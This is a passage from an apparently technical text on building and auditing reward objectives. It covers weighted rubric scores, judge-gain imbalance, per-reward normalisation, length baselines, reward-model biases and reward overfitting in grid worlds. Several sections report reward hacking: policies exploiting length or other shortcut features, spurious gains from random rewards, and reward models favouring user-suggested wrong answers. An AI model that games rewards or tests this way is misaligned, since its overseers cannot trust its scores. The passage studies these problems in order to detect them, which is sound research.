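If w₂ is zero, the second component drops out of the formula, but this ratio is still ρ because the two components are correlated. Any positive w₂ raises the ratio. With ρ at 0.74, the average in the 2009 development index, the squared ratio can't fall below 0.55 unless w₂ is negative. To make the second component a third as important as the first, a designer would need weights of about 1.40 and −0.40, so if the second component were schooling, a country would lose points by educating more children.

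This also shows a limit of the correlation ratio, which can reflect influence that comes entirely from a component's correlates. The ratio measures how well the component predicts the ranking. The component's weight times its standard deviation measures how much the score changes when only that component changes.

Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, describe a way of combining components that avoids the problem of scale and goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. It compares two countries at a time and adds up the weights of the components on which each is better. The country with the larger total wins. The units and spreads of the components don't affect the result, but neither does the size of a country's lead on a component. If accuracy had slightly more weight than readability, a summary that was more accurate by 0.001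 would beat one that was far more readable.

### The gain of a rubric criterion

The same problem arises with rubric rewards, even when all the criteria are yes-or-no questions. Instead of a bare yes or no, a judge model can give a graded score, such as the logarithm of the probability it assigns to "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to "no". The judge may be emphatic about some criteria and hesitant about others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines the gain Δ of a criterion as the judge's average score for responses that really meet it minus the average for responses that don't:

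Δ = E(D | Y = 1) − E(D | Y = 0)

D is the judge's score, and Y is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. If a is the average score for responses that fail the criterion, one can write any score as

D = a + ΔY + ε

where ε is noise that averages zero. Multiplying by the criterion's weight w gives wa + wΔY + wε. The term wa is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Meeting the criterion therefore raises the reward by w·Δ on average, and this product is the criterion's effective coefficient. Two criteria with weights of 0.5 and gains of 12 and 3 have effective coefficients of 6 and 1.5.

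Gains vary a lot between criteria. With Mistral-7B, a small language model, as the judge, they averaged 22 on the PointRubric dataset, with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion one standard deviation above the average therefore has about 2.5 times the gain of one that is one standard deviation below the average. A criterion's influence on a ranking also depends on more than its effective coefficient, because a criterion that every response meets can't separate them, however large its gain.

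Unequal gains can reverse a ranking. Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights of 1/3 and gains of 12, 3 and 3. One answer meets both of the criteria with a gain of 3, and another meets only the criterion with a gain of 12. If the better answer is the one that meets more criteria, the first should win. But it collects (3 + 3)/3 = 2 points on average and the other collects 12/3 = 4. With the average gain of 6 on every criterion, the first answer would have won by 2 points. The imbalance takes away 4 points, so it loses by 2. In general, the difference between two rewards is the sum of three parts:

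difference = lead with equal gains + effect of the imbalance + noise

The imbalance can also help the better answer. An answer that meets the high-gain criterion and one other would beat an answer that meets only the remaining criterion by 4 points instead of 2. On PointRubric, the raw scores from Mistral-7B ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly where the imbalance helped the better answer and 86.44% where it hurt. For a larger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 98.08% and 94.25%.

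### Why equal gains made the ranking worse

Subtracting a from each score and dividing by Δ makes every gain equal to 1, but this remedy made rankings less accurate when *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* tested it. The remedy requires the true labels, so it's possible only in an experiment. The share of groups of answers ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26% with Mistral-7B on PointRubric. With Qwen3.6-27B it fell from 84.89% to 79.14%, and on a second dataset from 36.99% to 21.95%.

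Dividing a criterion's scores by its gain also rescales their noise. Suppose the judge's scores typically vary by 2 points around their averages on every criterion. Dividing by a gain of 12 reduces this noise to 0.17, but dividing by a gain of 3 reduces it only to 0.67. Both criteria now have the same gain, but the second is four times as noisy. A small gain often means that the judge has trouble telling whether a response meets the criterion. The original scores gave such a criterion less influence, which was useful, though unplanned.

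The experiment computed the gains separately for each group of answers. A group in the second dataset has only six answers, so a gain could be small by chance. Equalising gains measured on a large sample might do less damage.

A milder remedy worked better. It splits all the judge's scores for a group of answers into a low cluster and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and clips any score outside the range between the two medians to the nearer one. An extreme score on one criterion can then no longer outweigh several moderate ones, while scores within the range keep their differences. The share of groups ranked entirely correctly rose slightly for Mistral-7B, from 75.30% to 77.22%, and from 36.99% to 42.12% for Qwen3.6-27B on the second dataset. When Mistral-7B was the model being trained, it averaged 52.2 on a writing benchmark with clipped rewards and 45.8 with raw ones.

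### Normalising each reward separately

Many engineers train language models with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which normalises rewards within a group of responses to the same prompt, as Feng and colleagues did with their length penalties. When there are several rewards, engineers usually add them up and then normalise the sum. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that the components with the highest variance can then dominate. Readability did so in the editor's score.

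Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order. They normalise each reward within the group, apply the weights, and only then add:

A = w₁(r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + w₂(r₂ − μ₂)/σ₂

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each reward within the group. The advantage A sets how strongly training encourages or discourages a response. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch. Accuracy and readability would now both have a standard deviation of 1, so equal weights would give them equal influence, apart from any correlations.

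The change also preserves information that GRPO loses. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and two responses, one of which gets 0 on both. GRPO assigns the responses advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other response gets 1 on one reward or on both. The new method assigns those same advantages in the first case but −1.41 and 1.41 in the second, so a response that earns both rewards is reinforced twice as strongly as a response that earns one.

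The drawback is that the relative value of the rewards changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose four summaries have accuracies of 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.98, and readabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. After normalisation, the lead of 0.01 in accuracy counts as much as a lead of about 0.52 in readability. If that 0.01 is only noise in the judge's marks, the model learns from the noise. Dividing by a small gain has the same weakness.

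In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the new method usually did better than GRPO. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools. Over five runs, the new method reached an average accuracy of 32.8%, against 30.2% for GRPO, and 80.7% of outputs had the correct format, against 76.3%. They trained a different model of the same size on mathematics, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME problems, it scored 29.4% with the new method and 23.1% with GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before training, so here the new method mainly avoided a loss of accuracy while making the answers shorter.

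Normalising still did not make the weights fully reliable. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length to 0.75 and then 0.5, which should have let more answers exceed the length limit. At those weights, the share of AIME answers over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and it clearly increased only at a weight of 0.25. Staying within the limit is much easier than solving the problems, so the model learned to do it at nearly any weight.

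Changing the form of the reward worked better than changing its weight. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. After this change, lowering the length weight steadily increased the number of long answers, as a designer would expect.

### When equal weights are good enough

Older research suggests that weights hardly matter. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared two kinds of linear model for predicting an outcome, such as a student's later grades, from several measurements. Proper models have weights that fit the known outcomes as closely as possible, while improper models have weights chosen more crudely, for example by making them all equal. He found that even improper models predicted better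 than experts' intuition, and called equal weighting "quite robust".

One rule described in Harford (2026), *The surprising power of simple predictions*, scores a marriage by how often the couple have sex minus how often they argue. In one set of data, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, while 28 of 30 happy couples did the opposite, so the rule classified 40 of 42 couples correctly. The sample was small, but later studies, also small, had similar results.

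Equal weights do well partly because, unlike fitted weights, they can't overfit a sample. Correlation between components also helps because it makes the choice of weights matter little, as it did in the development index. If that index's four components were on a common scale and every pair had a correlation of 0.74, an equally weighted version would have a correlation of 0.995 with the officially weighted one.

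A recent result with rubrics is similar. PointRubric gives "hard" criteria a weight of 3 and "soft" ones a weight of 1, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* tested whether a reward with these weights reproduced the official ranking better than one with equal weights. Across ten combinations of judge and scoring method, the official weights did better in four, worse in four and the same in two. This is surprising because the official ranking uses these 3 and 1 weights. Weights learned from labelled examples did better than equal ones in nine of the ten.

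The rule of equal weights assumes comparable scales, so none of this justifies the editor's score. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's advice to convert the measurements to standard scores or ranks first. Converting the editor's two uncorrelated criteria this way would reverse the order of about one pair in five.

Equal weights are therefore a sensible default when the components are on a common scale, each is known to point in the right direction, most are positively correlated, and the aim is to predict some outcome well on average. Effective weights need closer attention when the components have very different spreads or are negatively correlated, or when their relative importance is part of the goal. Equal weights are also a poor choice if one component must be able to outweigh the others. In the rubric for a baby's fever, they would let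 good advice about fluids make up for recommending aspirin.

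## Would a trivial score do just as well?

A trivial score, such as the length of a response, is even cruder than an equally weighted score, which still uses every component the designer chose. If the trivial score ranks a set of examples almost as well as the engineered objective does, those examples are little evidence that the rest of the engineering helps. The check takes almost no extra work because it reuses the preference pairs the designer already has.

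### Running the comparison

The summary score combines coverage with a penalty for distance from 120 words. Suppose it ranks 47 of 50 preference pairs correctly. The designer then runs three simpler scores on the same pairs and gets these invented results:

| Score | Pairs ranked correctly, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Same score for every summary, ties settled by coin toss | 25 on average |
| Coverage alone | 36 |
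| Length alone (closer to 120 words is better) | 46 |
| Full score | 47 |

The full score gets only one more pair right than length alone, though it does much better than a coin toss. For example, the two might disagree on five pairs, with the full score right on three and length right on two. A coin toss would get at least three of five right half the time, so these pairs don't show that adding coverage helps. Coverage alone gets 36 pairs right, so it isn't worthless, but length must also get at least 32 of those right.

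Length alone gives the wrong answer on only four pairs in this set. To find out whether coverage helps, the designer needs more pairs like those four, in which the better summary is further from 120 words. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a similar split for reward models, which are neural networks that learn to score responses from preference pairs. It reports accuracy separately for pairs whose preferred response is longer, which make up 58% of its data, and pairs whose preferred response is shorter. A model that got 90% of the first group right and 40% of the second would have an overall accuracy of 69%, even though it did worse than chance when the preferred response was shorter.

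Features that a program can count make good trivial scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and markers for bold text. For a walking robot, the score could be how long it stays upright. Even a fixed rule such as "always pick the first response" is worth trying, because it shows whether the file tends to list the better response first.

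A trivial score's accuracy varies so much between datasets that it has to be measured on the same dataset as the objective. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined artificial preference pairs. In one set, a larger Qwen3 model wrote the preferred response and a much smaller one wrote the other, and the preferred response was longer in about 82% of pairs. In a set made with Olmo 2 models, it was longer in 55%. An objective with 80% accuracy would therefore do worse than picking the longer response on the first set, but far better on the second.

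### Removing one component at a time

The table also shows how much each component of the summary score adds. Removing coverage leaves only the length penalty, and the score gets one fewer pair right. Removing the length penalty instead makes it get eleven fewer right. When a score has more components, the designer removes each in turn and counts again. Correlated components can hide each other's effects in this test. If a score rewards both the number of words and the number of sentences, removing either may change almost nothing, though removing both would change a lot. For this reason, it also helps to test components alone and in groups.

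The same test works on the input. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) cut the responses in three preference datasets to 50% or 40% of their tokens and trained reward models on what was left. These models did about as well as models trained on whole responses, and sometimes better, so the removed text had added little to the training.

Removing a component shows how much it contributes to ranking the existing examples, but not what happens when a system trains on the remaining objective. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a length penalty from a learned reward to remove the advantage of long responses. The language model they trained gave shorter responses, as intended, but also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. When they trained it without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy did not change. Features that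 raise a score are often correlated, so when length is no longer rewarded, training can exploit another feature instead. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on a fixed set of examples can distinguish a bias that has disappeared from one that has moved to another feature.

### Shuffling the labels

Counting the possible settings, as with the coin-tossing objectives, gives only a worst-case estimate of how well tuning can match the labels by chance. To measure this directly, a program can randomly swap the "better" and "worse" labels in about half of the pairs, then find which of the settings the designer tried best matches the new labels. Repeating this a few hundred times gives the range of agreement that tuning can reach by chance. A program has to do the search because a person would soon notice that the labels made no sense.

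Suppose the designer tried 20 settings and each ranked the pairs independently. On shuffled labels, a typical setting matches 25 of the 50 pairs, but the best of the 20 matches about 32. Real settings resemble one another, so the best would actually match somewhat fewer. The full score matches 47, which is too far above 32 for chance to explain.

However, length alone also gets 46. Shuffling breaks the labels' connection to length as well as to quality. A score that depends entirely on a shortcut therefore passes this test, just as it passes a test on held-out pairs from the same source.

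### A reward for length alone

A designer can also train one system on a trivial score and another on the original score, then compare the two. The best-known example concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which engineers fit a reward model to preference pairs and then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Singhal, Xu and colleagues studied this method in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), using three datasets: answers to general questions (WebGPT), answers to technical questions (Stack) and artificial conversations (RLCD). Training made the responses longer on all three. On WebGPT, the average rose from 100 tokens to 230.

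To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted the responses into buckets 20 tokens wide. They then compared the average reward before and after training within each bucket:

non-length gain = Σ (n_b / N) × (reward after − reward before, in bucket b)

Here n_b is the number of responses in bucket b and N is the total number of responses. If training only moved responses from short buckets to long ones, the non-length gain would be zero. On WebGPT, training raised the average reward by 0.82, but the non-length gain was only 0.02, or about 2% of that increase.

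They also replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone:

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

A response of exactly L tokens gets 1, and one half as long gets 0.5. Singhal and colleagues chose L separately for each dataset, so even this trivial score had a hand-tuned constant. Each win rate in the table is the share of comparisons that the trained model won against the same model before training. Language models judged these comparisons in place of humans.

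| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly by choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Pairs ranked correctly by the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Non-length share of the reward gain | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The reward models ranked pairs better than length did, by about 6 percentage points on WebGPT and 17 on RLCD, but they were almost no better as rewards. An objective can therefore beat a trivial score at ranking existing pairs and still be barely more useful for training.

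These results don't mean that length was all that mattered. The 2% is the lowest of the three shares, and it depends on the few WebGPT responses from before and after training that had similar lengths. When Singhal and colleagues kept the model closer to its starting point, the share was 15%. The judges may also favour long responses.

The length-only reward also changed more than the length of responses. On WebGPT, it produced responses of 118 tokens that won 56% of comparisons. Picking the longest of eight responses from the original model gave 141 tokens but won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a penalty for drifting from the original model prevented repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

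Random rewards can also raise a model's scores. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) credits Shao and colleagues with first showing, in 2025, that random or even incorrect rewards could produce large gains.

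Researchers disagree about why this happens. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. Another is that the training algorithm amplifies habits the model already has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) similarly argues that some random updates may reinforce an ability the model already has. The gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME problems, and Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. A designer who sees a benchmark score rise after training should therefore check whether a random reward would have raised it too.

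### Length and style in current reward models

Recent reward models depend less on length, though the results vary. *PIKA* (2025) used a reward model to choose among five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The model chose the longest response for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The correlation between length and reward was 0.31.

Results from RM-Bench, a test for reward models, show a similar improvement for style. *BiasReducer* (2026) explains that the hard part of this test uses pairs in which the better response has the plainer style, so a score that only rewarded elaborate style would get every pair wrong. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an older reward model with 27 billion parameters, gets 88.9% on the easy part and 42.1% on the hard part. The best model in the newer Skywork series gets 97.6% and 93.5%. The smallest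 model in that series gets only 54.8% on the hard part, so being newer doesn't guarantee that a reward model can ignore style.

Attempts to remove a preference for length can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school arithmetic, comparing a wrong answer to each problem with a concise correct answer and with a padded version of that correct answer. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171 and the padded ones 477. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually preferred the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Anyone using length as a trivial score should therefore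 try "shorter is better" as well as "longer is better".

Fein and colleagues found other biases in all five models. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right. A trivial score based on length would not reveal either problem.

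### Changing only the incidental feature

A more direct test is to change one feature of an example, keep everything else the same and see whether the score changes. Researchers call the altered example a counterfactual input. With a simple formula, a designer can work out the result by hand. The bad 60-word summary in the tuning set scored −0.60. Adding 60 words of filler leaves its coverage unchanged and raises its score to 0.60, only 0.10 below the good summary.

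Natural examples rarely isolate one feature, because a longer response often also has more lists and technical terms. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a language model to rewrite responses to add one feature, such as padding, jargon or vagueness, and then rewrite the results to remove it. The study compared the two rewritten versions so the effects of rewriting aren't mistaken for effects of the feature.

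Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked people to judge 100 pairs for each feature. The preferences of reward models and language model judges conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The features' average correlation was +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

Human judgements are needed here because a preference for a feature isn't always a mistake. The models chose responses with lists 89.5% of the time, but reward models disagreed with people in only about 15% of those comparisons, since people usually preferred the lists too. A trivial score such as length may also do well for a good reason, because longer answers may be more informative, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison with length shows that length could explain the score's success, but the designer still has to decide whether to reward length.

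Counterfactual inputs can also show that an objective computes something different from what its designer thought. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward function for a small grid world in which an agent gets 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise. The learned reward closely matched the true one in that world, but a map of which pixels affected it suggested that it gave 1 when no goal was visible and 0 when one was. This rule worked because an agent that reaches the goal covers it up.

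Michaud and colleagues confirmed the rule with images they made by hand. When they deleted the goal, the reward was close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal and put the agent on the first, the reward was close to 0. With many goals in view, the reward was negative.

Yet an agent trained on this reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a world with two goals. In that world, the learned reward was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative otherwise, so reaching a goal still gave the highest reward. The learned reward would fail badly in a world with an object that deleted all the goals, because the agent would head for that object. So a changed score is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the trained system will misbehave.

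The video game Seaquest gave a similar result. The learned reward depended mainly on the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. Hiding the display made the learned reward much noisier, but an agent trained on it still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display visible, an agent earned 712 points when trained on the learned reward and 1,746 when trained on the true reward.

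### Looking for features nobody thought to try

All these tests require someone to suspect a feature first. Regression makes it possible to check many at once. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used a language model to label conversations for 19 features. Two were wanted (helpfulness and harmlessness), and 17 were features that a reward model might learn by accident, such as eloquence and a positive tone. They then fitted this equation to the reward model's scores:

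reward = α + β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + … + β₁₉t₁₉ + error

Each t is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α allows for differences between prompts. The coefficient β, which Revel and colleagues call the feature imprint, estimates how much the feature adds to the reward when the other features stay the same. They compared reward models from before and after training on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. So the training worked as intended, but eloquent text still earned extra reward.

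Regressing a hand-written weighted sum on its own components would return the designer's weights. The method is more useful with features outside the formula, such as whether a summary opens with a quotation. It can't separate features that nearly always occur together, and Revel and colleagues dropped any feature if the others accounted for more than 80% of its variance. They also found that different language models sometimes gave different labels. They concede that they have no systematic way to find the unwanted features.

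*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents a method, Obj-Disco, that tries to find those features automatically. It starts with responses that a language model gave at successive stages of training. A second language model looks at the prompts where the current list of objectives predicts the reward worst and proposes new objectives in plain words. Obj-Disco selects the proposal that most reduces the error, checks that other models can score it consistently and that it follows a steady trend during training, then repeats. The result is a short list of weighted objectives. In tests with several reward models, training on this list achieved more than 90% of the reward achieved by training on the original reward model.

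Chen and colleagues also examined a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. One list weighted specific, clear practical advice at 0.35, longer responses at 0.27 and greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts at 0.08. Over 34 trials, the method found an undesirable objective in 58.8%, compared with 44.1% for checking a fixed list of 15 objectives. Asking a language model to guess from a random sample never found one.

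The method is expensive, its judge models have biases, and it found no undesirable objective in 14 of the 34 trials. A close fit to the reward doesn't rule out such a miss, because a list of objectives could omit one with a weight of 0.08 and still account for most of the reward.

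## Does the objective still work when the data, the training method or the constants change?

A designer can't tell from a fixed set of examples whether an objective will still work when conditions change. To find out, the designer can use examples from another source, train with a different algorithm or change the constants, and then check the results against the task metric. With constants tuned on short news reports, for example, the summary score ranked summaries of long reports in the wrong order. An objective can also fail when only the training method changes.

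### Overfitting a reward to a training method

Booth and colleagues define this failure by analogy with overfitting in ordinary machine learning. A learning context, in their terms, is an algorithm together with its settings and an environment. The settings, or hyperparameters, include the discount factor γ and the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the program's estimates. Let M be the task metric, D₁ the contexts in which the designer tuned the reward, and D the wider range of contexts in which people might use it. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if some other reward r₂ satisfies both of these conditions:

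E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁]

E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

Here E[M | r, D] is the average task metric of policies trained on r in the contexts D. So r₁ gives better results than r₂ in the contexts where the designer tuned it, but worse results overall.

Under this strict definition, a reward that works well everywhere still counts as overfit if another one is slightly worse in D₁ and slightly better across D. Whether a reward counts as overfit also depends on which contexts belong in D. A company that will always train its taxis with the same algorithm in the same simulator may not mind if the reward fails with other algorithms. Such a failure is a problem for researchers who compare algorithms, because a reward tuned with one algorithm gives that algorithm an unfair advantage. If they remove one part of an algorithm and performance drops, the part may have been useful, or the reward may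 have been overfit to the version that included it.

### Ranking thousands of rewards

Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting in Hungry Thirsty, the grid world in which they also watched 30 people write rewards. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves. An episode lasts 200 steps, and on each step a creature moves one square, eats or drinks. It can eat only at the food and when it isn't thirsty, and it counts as fed only if it has just eaten. After drinking, it has a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the creature is fed.

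The reward has four constants, written [a, b, c, d]:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Fed | c | d |

The task metric itself, written as a reward, is [0, 0, 1, 1].

In their largest experiment, Booth and colleagues chose each constant from nine values between −1 and 1. They excluded combinations that obviously favoured standing at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of each action's value in each state. They then ranked the rewards by the number of fed steps during training, and repeated this with other discount factors and learning rates.

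A second experiment compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks. DDQN estimates the value of actions, while PPO and A2C adjust the policy directly. Because these three algorithms take longer to train, the experiment used only 107 rewards, all written by the participants and all correct when food and water were close together.

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. Ignoring ties, it is the share of pairs of items in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

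| Rewards | Conditions compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 |
| | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 |
| | γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 |
| | Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

A τ of 0.07 means that about 53.5% of pairs of rewards kept their order when the discount factor changed, which is little better than the 50% expected by chance. Even for PPO and A2C, the figure is only 62.5%, although both algorithms had the same best reward, the task metric [0, 0, 1, 1].

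Some individual rewards gave very different results when γ changed. Over 1,000 further runs, agents trained with [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] were fed for an average of about 12,600 of the 400,000 training steps at γ = 0.99, and 94,300 at γ = 0.8.

### What the practitioners submitted

In the study of 30 practitioners, each participant chose a reward, an algorithm and its hyperparameters, and could earn a $10 bonus if their agent was among the ten best. Booth and colleagues then used standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C to test every reward the participants had tried. They counted a submitted reward as overfit if one of the participant's discarded rewards beat it by more than 20,000 fed steps with at least one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easiest layout, 15 had overfit.

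This test is looser than the formal definition. It doesn't check that the submitted reward was the better one with the participant's own algorithm and settings, so it can also count a participant who picked the wrong reward. A typical participant tried four rewards, so the three discarded ones, each tested with three algorithms, had nine chances to beat the submission. The threshold of 20,000 is also only 2% of the million steps in a training run.

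One participant tried the reward [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which averaged 138,092 fed steps with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which averaged 1,031. Dividing the submitted reward by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], close to the one they discarded. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so the difference in scale may well explain most of the failure. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) cites earlier evidence that algorithms can be very sensitive to reward scale.

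Booth and colleagues also used value iteration to check whether the submitted rewards expressed the right goal. This method calculates a nearly optimal policy from the rules of the environment, so the results don't depend on luck in trial-and-error learning. They counted a reward as valid in a layout if its best policy kept the creature fed as often as the best policy for the task metric. In the easiest layout, with food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards were valid. In the hardest, with them in opposite corners, only 47% were. Testing a reward in only one layout could therefore easily miss an error.

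### Judging states one at a time

Most participants (83%) chose the constants by ranking the states from best to worst and assigning numbers in that order, a natural method that led to many of the invalid rewards. Training maximises the sum of the rewards over time, but only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up or how often the creature would visit each state.

One participant submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which lets the creature earn about 100 points over 200 steps without eating anything, because it can stay at the water, keep drinking and collect about 0.5 on every step. The values look sensible when each state is considered separately, since meeting both needs is best, meeting one is half as good, and meeting neither is slightly bad.

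To eat, the creature has to leave the water. Compared with staying, it gains 0.5 for each step when it is fed and not thirsty, and loses 0.55 for each step when it is hungry and thirsty. Once it reaches the food, it gets about 9 fed steps on average before thirst returns, a gain of 4.5. Then it has to walk back thirsty. On the small grid, the food is 3 steps from the water in the easiest layout, so the creature loses 1.65 on the walk back. In the hardest layout the food is 9 steps away and the creature loses 4.95, which is more than it gained by eating.

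Thirst can also return on the way to the food, forcing the creature to turn back without eating. The chance of this is 27% over 3 steps and 61% over 9. Counting these failed trips, a trip gains roughly 1.6 points on average in the easiest layout and loses roughly 2 in the hardest, where the best policy is therefore to stay at the water. Changing the second constant from 0.5 to 0 would make the long trip worthwhile again, because waiting at the water would no longer earn anything.

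The same participant had said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the creature would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Knowing about the problem was evidently not enough to avoid it. Calculating the return for a simple policy, such as staying at the water, would have revealed the mistake in a minute.

### Noise, slow learning and wrong goals

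Chance also lowers rank correlations, so the low values don't prove that nearly every reward depends on the training method. Each reward's rank is based on only ten runs. If luck affects those results a lot, two rankings made under identical conditions would disagree too. Ranking the same rewards twice, changing only the random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in a run), would measure that disagreement. If those two rankings had a correlation of only 0.3, for example, a correlation of 0.07 between discount factors would be much less striking.

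Repeated runs suggest that luck mattered. In the first ten runs, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] averaged 232,055 fed steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 more runs, the averages were about 138,900 and 15,000, so the gap shrank by nearly half. Results chosen because they are extreme tend to be partly due to luck.

The best rewards also varied less than the original rankings suggested. The best reward at γ = 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. At γ = 0.8, it averaged about 107,300 fed steps over 1,000 runs, compared with about 87,700 for the reward originally ranked first. It also did slightly better than the top-ranked reward at γ = 0.5, so a single reward worked well at all three discount factors. It did less well at the higher learning rate, with about 53,800 fed steps compared with 76,700 for the best reward there. How well some rewards work clearly depends on the training method, but correlations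 near zero probably exaggerate how much.

A low rank could also mean slow learning rather than a wrong goal, since the ranking counted fed steps during training. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best. Food 9 steps away keeps 91% of its value at γ = 0.99 but only 0.2% at γ = 0.5.

A designer can tell a wrong reward from a failure to learn by writing down one good trajectory and comparing its return with that of the trained policy. If the good trajectory has the higher return, training failed to find it, and a better algorithm would help. If the trained policy has the higher return but does worse on the task metric, the reward is wrong, and a better algorithm would not help.

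Hungry Thirsty is also just one small grid world, so it can't show how common reward overfitting is elsewhere. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that most algorithms are sensitive mainly to between one and three hyperparameters, but which ones matter often changes from one dataset to another. This makes it risky to rely on a single training setup, although the finding concerns algorithm settings, not rewards. More encouragingly, *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) describes a learned reward for landing a simulated spacecraft that still trained a good policy after the researchers added wind, though this was only one change to one task.

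### Training a new policy from scratch

A reward can look good because of the policy trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) examined a common method that alternates between improving a policy and fitting a reward to comparisons of that policy's behaviour. Researchers usually judge the reward by how well that same policy does. McKinney and colleagues instead froze the finished reward, trained a new policy on it from a random start and measured the new policy with the true reward.

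In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues varied how much training the first policy got while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More training improved the first policy but made the new one worse. With 8 million steps of training, nearly all the comparisons involved good running. With 1 million, they covered a wider range of behaviour. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward from the longer training fitted good running too closely and so gave poor guidance to an untrained policy, which has to get through bad behaviour before it can run well.

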